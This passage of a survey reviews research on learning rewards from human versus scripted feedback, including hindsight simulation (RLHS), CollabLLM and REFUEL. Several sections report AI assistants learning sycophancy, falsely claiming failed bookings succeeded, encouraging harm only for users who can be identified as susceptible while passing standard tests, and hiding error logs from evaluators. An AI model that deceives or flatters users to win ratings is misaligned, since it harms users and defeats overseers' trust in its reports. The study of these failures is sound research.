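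People did better than the script on the Ant task, in which a four-legged robot has to run. The instructions told them to prefer clips where the robot stood upright, and only then to consider its speed. The task's true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but people's preference guided the robot better. This is weak evidence that people have useful foresight, because the researchers had written the priority into the instructions.

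In the racing game Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it seldom earns the reward for it. The human evaluators tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their feedback did better than one trained with the same algorithm on the true reward. In Q*bert, however, the agent trained on human feedback never beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

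Christiano and colleagues ran each human experiment once, each scripted robot experiment five times, and each scripted game experiment three times. On two of the robot tasks, the human evaluator was one of the researchers. Differences between human and scripted feedback on a single task could therefore be due to chance or to one person's habits.

The instructions also limited what the comparison could reveal about foresight. Contractors were told, "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." In the Atari games, they also had to disregard how the agent got into its situation. People who followed these rules would answer much as the standard script does. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later found that a few words about "immediate outcomes" could shift people's answers in the delivery task, so an explicit rule to ignore the future may well have affected the contractors' answers.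 Similar results from people and scripts under such a rule don't show that people are naturally short-sighted.

To let people judge the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues also had to remove the original rewards' penalty on large joint forces, which viewers can't see in a video. A script can score anything in the reward formula, including quantities that people can't observe.

The scripted answers sometimes produced a learned reward with more foresight than the script had. Robots trained with 1,400 scripted answers did slightly better on average than robots trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned to give credit to behaviour that is usually followed by high reward. Foresight in a learned reward therefore doesn't prove that the evaluator looked ahead.

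### Mistakes and different goals

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) extended this work to nine games. They first trained the agent to imitate an expert player and then improved it with comparisons between 1.7-second clips. In most games, feedback from people and from the standard script produced similar results. Human feedback produced better results in Beamrider and clearly worse results in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

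An agent trained on scripted answers can fail because the reward model fits the answers badly or because the agent doesn't learn to maximise the predicted reward. Ibarz and colleagues point out that an agent trained on human answers can also fail because people press the wrong key or want something different from what the game rewards.

The researchers estimated that people gave the wrong answer in 5 to 10 per cent of comparisons. To test the effect of such errors, they randomly reversed a share of the script's answers and trained agents on the result. Error rates in that range made little difference in most games but seriously harmed performance in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare. Lee and colleagues later found that errors in 10 per cent of answers often harmed performance in their robot tasks.

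Mistakes explained only part of the gap. In Montezuma's Revenge, people also punished the agent for dying, although dying does not lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, people cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit when play restarted.

The behaviour in Pong and Breakout is a clear case of short-sighted human feedback. Hitting the ball usually leads to points, and many 1.7-second clips may contain no point, so a hit can be the best sign of good play a person sees. Rewarding hits for their own sake gives the agent a reason to lose points. Reversing scripted answers at random would never produce this behaviour, because random errors don't favour hits over points.

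Ibarz and colleagues had expected people to help in games that require a lot of exploration. Their annotators did prefer clips in which the agent seemed to explore in particular directions, but this created what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour. The same kind of encouragement had helped the agent in Enduro, but here agents got stuck, much as the robots did when praised in the grid-world experiments. Experiments with the standard script could not have revealed either the benefit or the harm, because the script gives no credit for progress that the true reward leaves out.

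### Fifty people for every pair

A person's answers may differ from a script's because that person is careless or unusual. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, reduced this problem by showing every pair of clips to 50 people and using the most common answer. The 2,033 participants, from 46 countries, could choose either clip, call a tie or say they couldn't tell.

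The agent was a simulated two-legged walker that had to learn to stand, walk or run. It received ten rounds of feedback, with 100 comparisons used from each, and then continued training without any more. Metcalf and colleagues divided each agent's return by that of an agent trained on the true reward, so a score of 1 means that the two did equally well:

| Task | One round of feedback: people, script | Until the last round: people, script | After the last round: people, script |
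|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66, 0.54 | 0.59, 0.60 | 0.61, 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.87, 0.69 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.80, 0.91 |
| Run | 1.01, 0.96 | 0.40, 0.42 | 0.53, 0.60 |

The first column comes from a separate test in which people and the script judged the same clips. People's answers produced better agents in all three tasks. A score near 1 at this stage means only that the agent had got nearly as far as the one trained on the true reward, so it may still have run badly. During the full training, the two kinds of feedback gave similar results until the last round, after which agents trained on the script's feedback were ahead in every task.

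Metcalf and colleagues attribute the early advantage to ties. At the start, most clips showed a robot moving almost at random, and people often said neither clip was better. The script never recorded a tie in that round, because one clip always earned slightly more. This fits the finding of Lee and colleagues that an undecided evaluator can be more useful than the standard one. If ties are the reason, a script that also records them should close much of the early gap.

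The gap at the end is harder to explain. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people could no longer guide the agent as well once most clips looked close to the target behaviour. But agreement among the 50 people rose during training, from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Agreement among people therefore didn't guarantee useful answers. In another test on the first round, the researchers trained agents on only the 100 pairs with the most agreement. These agents scored 0.56 at walking, compared with 0.87 for agents trained on randomly chosen pairs. The first group also did worse at standing (0.55 against 0.66) but slightly better at running (1.08 against 1.01). Agents trained on the pairs with the least agreement scored worst in every task.

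Metcalf and colleagues' scoring also favoured the script, because they scored the agents with the task's own reward formula, which the script had used to produce its answers. An agent that learned exactly what people wanted would still lose points wherever their preferences differed from the formula. For example, the agent that learned to walk from human answers was actually running, with both feet off the ground at times. The scores alone don't show whether people missed a failure that the formula penalised or had a looser idea of walking.

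As in the earlier experiments, the instructions told people to consider only the behaviour in the video. The results are therefore good evidence about how a crowd judges visible movement, but little evidence about whether people anticipate what the robot will do next.

### Whether scripts pick the right algorithm

Researchers mostly use scripts to compare algorithms, so a difference between scripts and people matters less if the same algorithm performs best with both. In the first round of Metcalf and colleagues' experiment, the script and the crowd agreed on 75 per cent of pairs in walking, 71 per cent in standing and 58 per cent in running. Running had the least agreement but also the smallest difference in performance, so the share of matching answers is a poor guide to whether a script can replace people.

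*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared three methods using both human and scripted answers. The paper's new method trains a policy to act more like the preferred clip than the rejected one, without fitting a reward. The other two used rewards from the *Preference Transformer* reward model, one with the IQL learning algorithm and the other with CQL. With human answers on simulated running and hopping, the average scores were 78.8 for the new method, 67.8 for IQL and 62.2 for CQL.

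With scripted answers, the new method and IQL did about as well as with human answers, and the new method still had the highest average. CQL did much worse, so a researcher who tested it only with a script would have underestimated how well it works with people. *Preference Transformer* had reported the opposite problem in some easy tasks, where existing methods did better with scripted answers. No fixed correction can therefore convert scripted results into human ones. The size of the difference can depend on the learning algorithm even when the reward model has the same design.

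### Measuring how far a learned reward is from the true one

Even when a script supplies the true reward, different measures of an algorithm's success can disagree. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, reviewed the measures researchers use when robots learn from simulated users. They considered rewards of the form w · φ, a weighted sum of features of the robot's path. One group of measures is based on how close the learned weights are to the true ones, and the other on how much true reward the robot earns when it follows the learned weights.

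In one of their examples, a robot chooses a path by trading off its length against its jerkiness. The user gives both equal weight, 0.5 and 0.5. One algorithm might estimate the weights as 0.4 and 0.6, and another as 0.6 and 0.4:

| | Estimate A (0.4, 0.6) | Estimate B (0.6, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the true weights (1 = same direction) | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Reward lost on a first route | 0.08 | 0.52 |
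| Reward lost on a second route | 0.17 | 0 |

Estimates A and B are equally close to the true weights, but on the first route B loses more than six times as much reward as A. On the second route only B leads to the best possible path, so which estimate is better depends on the route tested. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that, in the worst case, weights almost identical to the true ones can lead to an unlimited loss of reward, and that good performance in one setting does not guarantee it in another.

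Simulations of a mobile robot, a car and a robot arm serving drinks tested whether this happens outside specially constructed examples. Similarity of the weights had an average correlation of only 0.41 to 0.45 with the reward earned. Reward earned in one setting correlated with reward earned in another at 0.44 for the mobile robot, 0.48 for the car and 0.80 for the arm. Testing an algorithm in several new settings is therefore safer than relying on one score, whichever measure it uses.

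Researchers can't apply either group of measures directly to real people, because nobody knows people's true weights. They can instead test how well the learned reward predicts a person's answers to new comparisons, but Wilde and Alonso-Mora warn that the result depends on the comparisons chosen. If every clip ends before the consequences appear and researchers tell people to judge only what they see, a reward model that ignores the future could predict the answers very well.

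## Ratings given before and after the outcome is known

People comparing clips of a robot can follow an instruction to judge only what they see, but people rating advice can't, because the quality of advice depends on what happens when someone acts on it. A shopper who asks an assistant which television to buy and then rates the conversation doesn't have the television yet, so the rating includes a forecast of how the purchase will turn out.

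That score is an immediate rating. A hindsight rating is the score the same shopper gives after the television arrives. If shoppers' forecasts were accurate, or wrong only at random, the two ratings would favour the same assistants on average. But the forecast depends heavily on what the assistant has told the shopper. An assistant can earn a higher immediate rating by recommending a better television or by describing the same one more favourably, and training reinforces whichever raises the rating. In the delivery task, by contrast, the van could not give people false information about the map.

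### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update reached all users the next day, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The updated model was overly agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday 27 April, staff changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

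OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. OpenAI's shorter statement earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the flattery to too much focus on "short-term feedback" and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The company planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

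The tests before release had a similar weakness. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, judging by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If immediate ratings favour flattery, a flattering model will do well on a test that relies on them. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model based on the favourable results.

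The episode shows that the problem can reach a product with 500 million weekly users, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. The update also changed how the model handled memory and recent data. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and does not quantify how much each change contributed. Some users may also have approved of flattery because they enjoyed it, without predicting its effects.

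### Training on simulated approval

An experiment can change only the feedback and keep everything else the same. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained assistants on approval from simulated users, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round, the assistant talked to simulated users for one or two turns, and a language model produced the users' ratings. Training then made the highest-rated replies more likely and the lowest-rated replies less likely.

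| Situation | What simulated users rewarded | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| A booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error | Not hearing about the error | To claim the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| A user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for the plan | To encourage it |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
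| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The booking task is the clearest example of a misleading immediate rating. The user approves because the trip seems to be booked, but would presumably withdraw that approval after discovering there was no ticket. The original model almost never behaved badly in the four situations, apart from some of its advice about harmful actions. After a few rounds of training, harmful behaviour was common in all of them.

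Most real people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use, so Williams and his co-authors repeated the second task with a mixture of users. Even when only 2 per cent rewarded such encouragement, the assistant learned to recognise them from clues about their character. It encouraged drug use with them and behaved properly with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were the same as before training, so a developer who looked only at averages could miss the problem entirely.

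The remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data, although it improved scores on the standard tests. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the assistant from lying, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. A later rating might not reveal this, because a user who decides not to travel may never learn that the tool was broken.

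Williams and colleagues list short-sightedness as one of four reasons why real users might give such feedback, along with a taste for validation, ignorance of what the assistant has done, and a deliberate wish to encourage harm. The experiments do not separate these causes. Because the researchers prompted the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, the results show the effect of training on such feedback, not how many people give it. Similar behaviour appeared in Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. In conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly, so the effect of a longer judging window is still unclear.

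### Judging from incomplete evidence

The booking assistant succeeds because the user can't see the error. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF rewards in this situation. Let G(s) be the true return of a sequence of events s. The evaluator sees only observations O(s), such as a log file, and forms a belief B about what might have happened. The evaluator's estimate of the return is

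$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid O(s)\big)\,G(s')$$

Standard RLHF treats this estimate as the return of what actually happened. With unlimited comparisons, it favours the policy with the highest average G_obs, written J_obs, instead of the highest average true return, J. The difference between the two is

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar E^{+} - \bar E^{-}$$

where Ē⁺ is the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates the return, and Ē⁻ is the average amount by which the evaluator underestimates it.

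Suppose the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best. The policy that looks best then has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best one, so its J_obs minus J must be larger. This requires more overestimation, less underestimation or both. Lang and colleagues call more overestimation deceptive inflation, because the agent looks better by making the evaluator too optimistic. They call less underestimation overjustification, because the agent spends effort proving its worth and achieves less as a result.

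Lang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that installs software. It earns 1 point for installing a driver and loses 5 for a failed attempt to install a second package. If the error appears in the log, the evaluator scores the work at −4. If the assistant suppresses the error message, an evaluator who assigns probability p to a hidden failure gives a score of 1 − 5p. This is higher than −4 unless p is 1, so even a very suspicious evaluator gives a higher score when the error is hidden. Lang and colleagues also ran simulations in which hiding errors carried a penalty. The agent hid errors when the evaluator was trusting enough, and switched to ordinary logging at the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

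Too much suspicion from the evaluator causes overjustification. Some installations print nothing when they succeed, and an evaluator who doubts that no output means success will reward an assistant for producing long logs that nobody wants to read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a student who spends a whole meeting proving how hard they worked last week and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

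The theorem covers only cases where the best policy and the best-looking policy differ in the way described, so it does not show that RLHF always produces deceptive policies. It also assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, and that the evaluator's choices follow the usual logistic formula applied to expected returns. The evaluator does not know the agent's policy; an ideal reasoner who knew both the policy and the environment exactly would estimate the policy's average return correctly, and the gap would disappear.

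A designer who knows what the evaluator believes can correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases and found the best policy in three, while standard RLHF found it in none. In some tasks, several different goals would produce the same feedback, so even perfect knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs leaves the right behaviour uncertain. Real people's beliefs are also much harder to describe than a simulated evaluator's. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest describing beliefs in terms of a few features that people care about, a proposal that is still theoretical. Their example is an earlier experiment in which people praised a robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it. A system with a model of what people thought they saw would learn to reward grasping.

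*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) studies agents that answer questions whose true answers the evaluator can't observe. If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every agent that meets the paper's standard of robust capability reports what the evaluator would believe. The risk remains if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but makes some in later situations.

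Lang and colleagues deliberately leave out false statements by the assistant, a problem that matters for advice. In their model, observations depend only on the state of the world, so an assistant can't tell the evaluator that an investment is growing when it is shrinking. Their evaluator is also uncertain about events that have already happened, while the shopper who doesn't have a television yet is uncertain about the future.

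### Mistaken beliefs about consequences

An evaluator may see everything and still be wrong about the outcome. Shaheen, West and Zhang, in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested how beliefs about outcomes affect feedback in a randomised trial with 211 people. All participants helped plan a route for a cartoon elf to reach a cookie on a grid without falling into holes. Some read that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery near the holes. They never saw the elf move, so they could not learn from the outcome which description was right.

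Participants gave feedback by choosing between two routes, dragging points to correct a route, and placing obstacles that forced the elf to replan. People who had read in the instructions about slippery ground favoured safer detours in all three kinds of feedback. Participants also estimated how likely the elf was to slip. Differences in perceived risk accounted for a little over half of the instructions' effect on feedback on maps that looked grassy, and about a third on maps that looked icy. The rest may have had other causes, such as people doing what they thought the instructions implied.

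The participants were mostly undergraduates at one university, and the two descriptions differed far more sharply than people's beliefs do in most real misunderstandings. Still, the trial shows how beliefs about consequences can look like preferences. If the ground is stable, a program built on the assumption that people know this will infer that they like long routes.

Showing people what happens could correct the mistake, but Shaheen and colleagues warn that it may not be enough. A cautious person might never let the agent try the shortcut, and people can hold on to their beliefs despite contrary evidence.

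### How hindsight simulation works

*RLHS* proposes collecting ratings after the outcome is known. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and letting people suffer the results of bad advice would be unethical, so the method simulates outcomes. A language model, acting as a world model, predicts what happens after the user makes a decision, and the evaluator sees this prediction before giving feedback.

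Let z be the user's state of mind after the conversation, and let U(s,z) be the benefit the user can expect if the facts are s and the user acts as z leads them to act. The foresight value and the hindsight value are

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_W}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

The foresight and hindsight values both average U over possible facts. The foresight value takes those facts from the user's belief b, which the assistant's reply may have distorted, while the hindsight value takes them from the world model's distribution P_W. The reply can affect the user's decision in both formulas, but it can change the assumed facts only in the foresight value.

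In one example from *RLHS*, a simulated shopper wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Televisions A and C both have 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438, respectively. Television B costs $1,010, but its listing does not specify the resolution. An assistant trained on immediate feedback told the shopper that B was the cheapest with 8K, and the shopper chose it. An assistant trained with hindsight correctly recommended C.

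The researchers measured true utility with a formula. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that lacks the required feature scores −1. Any other purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid. C therefore scores 1, and A scores 1,438/1,860, or 0.77. If B does not have 8K, it scores −1. Before delivery, however, a shopper who believes the false claim that B has 8K expects to get the right television for $428 less than C, so only the rating given after delivery reflects the missing feature.

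For this to work, the world model's prompt must leave out the assistant's reply. If the prompt included the claim that B has 8K, the world model might simulate the delivery of an 8K television, and the assistant would receive a good hindsight rating for lying. The prompt should include which item the shopper chose, but the facts about that item should come from a source other than the reply.

Training works as follows:

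1. A simulated shopper consults the chatbots of two shops, each with three items for sale.
2. After each conversation, the shopper reasons about the options and decides to buy one item or nothing.
3. The world model simulates the result, such as whether the chosen item has the required feature.
4. A language-model judge reads both conversations and the results, and picks the shop with the better service.
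5. The developers train the assistant on these choices.

In ordinary training on immediate feedback, the judge chooses before any result is available. In partial hindsight, the judge learns limited information, such as whether the purchase met the shopper's requirement. In oracle hindsight, the judge has full information.

### Shops, restaurants and courses

The experiments covered shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Each task had ten categories and offered three options at a time, with a price and eight other features. The assistant had access to these features, but the user had to ask about them. The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B acted as both the evaluator and the main world model. For each task, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation.

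They trained the assistants with two common methods. PPO uses a reward model in the usual way, while DPO adjusts the assistant directly from the comparisons. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Training | Average satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
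| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

A satisfaction score of 0.97 equals about 4.9 on the original 1-to-5 scale. But an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71 per cent of these shoppers bought something without the feature they needed, because only such purchases score below zero. PPO also produced significantly lower utility than DPO when the feedback was immediate. This may be because PPO is better at finding replies that score well, which lowers utility when the score is misleading.

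In the restaurant and course tasks, training Llama-3-8B on immediate feedback again raised immediate satisfaction and lowered true utility, while hindsight improved utility substantially.

Some of the effects carried over when Llama-3-8B, trained only on shopping, was given standard tests of truthfulness, sycophancy and privacy. Its average accuracy on one set of hallucination tests was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight. On a test of how much answers change with the user's stated preferences, where lower is better, its score went from 0.685 to 0.700 with immediate feedback and to 0.667 with hindsight. These changes are small, but they suggest that the model learned more than a rule about shop listings.

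### The study with 200 people

The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people recruited online in the United States. Both versions were trained with DPO, one on immediate feedback and the other on partial hindsight. Each participant saw one of ten shopping scenarios and could ask about the required feature or the price before deciding whether to buy. The chatbot's answers were prepared in advance.

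Participants rated the service as soon as they had decided whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement, while non-buyers received no new information. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The regret rate reflects how often they returned it.

| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
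|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The differences in hindsight rating, utility and regret were all statistically significant. Ratings of the first assistant dropped sharply once people learned the outcome, while ratings of the second hardly changed. People who gave the second assistant high immediate ratings tended to get better results, but immediate ratings of the first were not significantly related to results.

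This is strong evidence that people can be satisfied with bad advice until they see the result. The size of the effect elsewhere is less certain. Each assistant's results depend on prepared answers to only ten scenarios, even though about 100 people rated each one. The purchases were imaginary, and someone spending $1,000 of their own money might have checked the assistant's claims more carefully.

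People gave the two assistants nearly equal immediate ratings, which shows that they couldn't tell which one was misleading them, but not that they preferred the misleading one. Developers choosing between the assistants by these ratings would have had almost no reason to pick one over the other. The evidence that immediate feedback pushes an assistant towards false claims comes from training with a language model as the evaluator.

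The researchers compared the choices of that evaluator, a language model, with people's choices in ten scenarios from the training set. Thirty people judged each scenario, and the model's choice matched the majority's every time. Its decisions about what to buy matched people's 95 per cent of the time. But ten scenarios are too few to establish near-perfect agreement, because an evaluator that matched the majority only 74 per cent of the time would have about a 5 per cent chance of matching all ten.

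*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports further evidence that RLHF makes models more indifferent to the truth. But it reuses the Llama models trained for *RLHS*, so it extends the tests but does not independently repeat the training.

### How hindsight can still mislead

The case for hindsight simulation in *RLHS* does not require a perfect world model. If the world model's errors don't depend on the assistant's reply, the assistant has no reason to distort the model's predictions. But the assistant can still benefit from existing errors, because it influences what the user chooses.

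Suppose the world model wrongly represents television B as having 8K resolution. In the simulation, B would then be the cheapest suitable television, so buying it would earn a utility of 1, while buying C would earn 1,010/1,438, or 0.70. Training would favour an assistant that sends shoppers to B, even though B's real utility is −1 and C's is 1. Keeping the reply away from the world model stops the assistant from creating this error, but the assistant could still learn to exploit it. The theorem about learnable mistakes in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives a reason to take this possibility seriously, although it concerns a different task.

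To test a weaker world model, the researchers replaced the 70-billion-parameter model with Llama-2-7B, the assistant's own model. With PPO, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback. This is encouraging, but checking whether a purchase has a required feature is much easier than predicting the effects of medical or career advice. Random errors in those predictions may do little harm, but errors that always favour the same kind of advice could consistently mislead the assistant.

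Partial hindsight also leaves out what would have happened if the user had chosen differently. In one reported failure, a shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Dishwasher A cost $950 and dishwasher B cost $770, and both had them. The assistant trained with partial hindsight mentioned only A, and the shopper bought it. A shopper who learned only that the purchase met the requirement would have had no reason to complain about paying $180 too much. The purchase's true utility was 770/950, or 0.81, which accounts for the overpayment that the shopper could not see.

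A similar problem affects people who buy nothing. In the human study, they learned nothing more before their second rating, so someone the assistant had wrongly discouraged would never have found out. The booking assistant that talked users out of their trips would be just as hard to detect. Oracle hindsight could reveal such losses, but outside a simulated shop the evaluator would need reliable information about all the options the user turned down.

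The outcomes in these experiments also came immediately after the decision. *RLHS* includes a mathematical result about longer delays. If the evaluator sees N steps after the conversation, the outcomes beyond that point can change the difference in utility between two assistants by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards at each step, and γ is the user's discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 points when N is 0, about 3.1 when N is 10, and less than 0.05 when N is 50. Hindsight therefore becomes reliable once it covers enough of the future, provided the evaluator judges the outcomes correctly and the simulation is accurate.

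A short period of hindsight can make advice worse. In the task where users were unsure about trying something harmful, Williams and colleagues had the simulated users enjoy the experience and give higher ratings afterwards. The assistant learned to leave out the risks because it received those ratings before any harm appeared. Similarly, an evaluator might see a user enjoy a first cigarette but not see the harm from the years of smoking that follow. Extending the simulation would include the later harm, but the world model would then have to predict many more of the user's decisions, including what they might say if they came back for more advice.

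## Scoring an action by a forecast of what follows

In hindsight simulation, the evaluator scores a finished conversation only after its outcome has been simulated. A program can do something similar for a single reply by simulating the rest of the conversation, scoring the result and using that score as the reply's reward. The learner then doesn't need to consider future rewards, because the reward for the reply already accounts for the later turns.

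### Multiturn-aware rewards

CollabLLM, the training method that Wu and colleagues developed, works this way. Let h be the conversation so far, m a candidate reply and g the user's goal. The multiturn-aware reward is

$$MR(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(f \mid h, m)}\big[R^*(h, m, f \mid g)\big]$$

Here f is a possible continuation, and R* scores the whole conversation. The reward is the average of R* over the continuations that might follow the reply.

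To estimate that average, the assistant and a user simulator continue the conversation after each candidate reply. In the experiments, each candidate had three continuations of at most two further turns. Comparing two replies could therefore take 12 simulated user messages, 12 further replies and six conversation scores.

The conversation score has three parts:

$$R^* \approx \text{task success} - \min(\lambda \times \text{tokens},\, 1) + \text{judge's rating}$$

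The first part is task success, such as whether the final code passes its tests. The second penalises length, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The third is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the assistant was. For coding and maths, the penalty per token (λ) was 0.0005, so the penalty reached its limit at 2,000 tokens. Even the best maths model averaged 2,370 tokens per conversation, so the penalty would often stop rising before a conversation ended.

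In the clarifying-question example, if the conversation score is the sum of the two ratings, asking now scores 7 and answering at once scores 5. If the program simulated no further turns, asking would still score 2 and answering would still score 4.

This reward can also favour guessing. If the hasty guess is right for 30 per cent of users, it scores 4 + 5 = 9 with them and 5 with everyone else, an average of 6.2, so asking is still better. If the guess is right for 60 per cent of users, the average rises to 7.4 and training should favour guessing. Whether the assistant learns to ask at the right times therefore depends on how often the simulated users' requests are ambiguous.

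In a real example from Wu and colleagues, a user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. One reply immediately supplied code that also removed common words, which the user had not requested. Another began with questions about the user's preferences. A language model used to rate helpfulness scored the immediate code higher. The multiturn-aware reward was much higher for the questions, especially with two or three simulated turns, because the conversation that followed them ended with correct code.

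### CollabLLM in simulation and with people

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and compared the trained model with the original, which they tested with and without a prompt telling it to ask questions. The results below are for the version of CollabLLM trained with online DPO, which generates new comparisons as the model learns. All figures are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Original model | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
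|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target document | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code that passes its tests | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Correct maths answers | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| Interactivity, documents | 46.0 | 62.0 | 92.0 |
| Interactivity, code | 22.0 | 33.7 | 52.0 |
| Interactivity, maths | 44.0 | 46.0 | 60.0 |

Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18.5 per cent in task performance over the prompted model, with absolute gains of between 2 and 4 points. Interactivity improved much more, but the judge's rating had rewarded it directly during training.

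A separate test on document writing gives better evidence that the forecast itself helps. The researchers trained models on the same kind of conversation score, calculated either immediately after the reply or after one, two or three simulated turns. The models trained with simulated turns wrote documents closer to the target, used fewer tokens and were more interactive. Simulating more turns generally helped, but the researchers chose two to limit the cost.

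In the user study, 201 people each wrote a document with one of the three assistants over at least eight exchanges. Wu and colleagues report 17.6 per cent higher satisfaction with CollabLLM. Its users finished 10.4 per cent faster than users of the original model and 15.6 per cent faster than users of the prompted one. About 57 per cent of CollabLLM users scored their document 9 or 10, compared with 39 per cent of the original model's users.

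The study shows that people liked the trained assistant, but it doesn't show that forecasting was the reason. No group used a model fine-tuned in the same way on single-reply scores, so any additional training might have produced part of the gain. Participants also rated their own documents immediately after finishing them.

### Comparing two futures from the same point

Wu and colleagues argue that earlier methods for multi-turn training learn from finished conversations and do not model what a different reply would have caused. They include REFUEL in this group, which seems unfair, because REFUEL also generates alternative futures. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, describe a procedure with four steps:

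1. The current assistant talks to a simulated user until the conversation ends.
2. The program returns to a randomly chosen turn, where the assistant writes another reply and continues to the end again.
3. A reward model scores both conversations.
4. Training changes how strongly the assistant favours one reply over the other, until the change matches the difference in scores.

Let s be the conversation up to the chosen turn, y and y′ the two replies, and R and R′ the scores of the conversations that followed. Training fits

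$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid s)} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y' \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y' \mid s)}\right] \approx R - R'$$

where η sets how far the policy moves. Suppose an assistant asks half the time and answers at once half the time, and η is 1. Scores of 7 and 5 then raise its chance of asking to 88 per cent.

Each reply has only one continuation, so the scores are noisy. If a hasty guess turns out right in 30 per cent of continuations, asking scores 2 points more than answering in 70 per cent of pairs and 2 points less in the rest. With enough pairs, the regression fits the average difference of 0.8, and the chance of asking rises to 69 per cent. Taking differences removes some noise, since the effect of an easy topic that raises both scores cancels out. It also saves the memory that a critic would need as a second large network.

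REFUEL also corrects a mismatch between training and use. Developers often train an assistant only on the last reply of conversations that another model began, but in use the assistant must continue from its own earlier replies, including mistakes that never appeared in training. REFUEL therefore trains on conversations that the current assistant produced.

Gao and colleagues tested the two changes separately, using Llama-3-8B as the assistant and Llama-3.1-70B as the user. GPT-4 compared the resulting conversations with those of the original assistant. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won, averaged over five turns, for four methods with the same basic update:

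| Source of the earlier turns | Training on the last reply only | Training on any turn, scored at the end |
|---|---|---|
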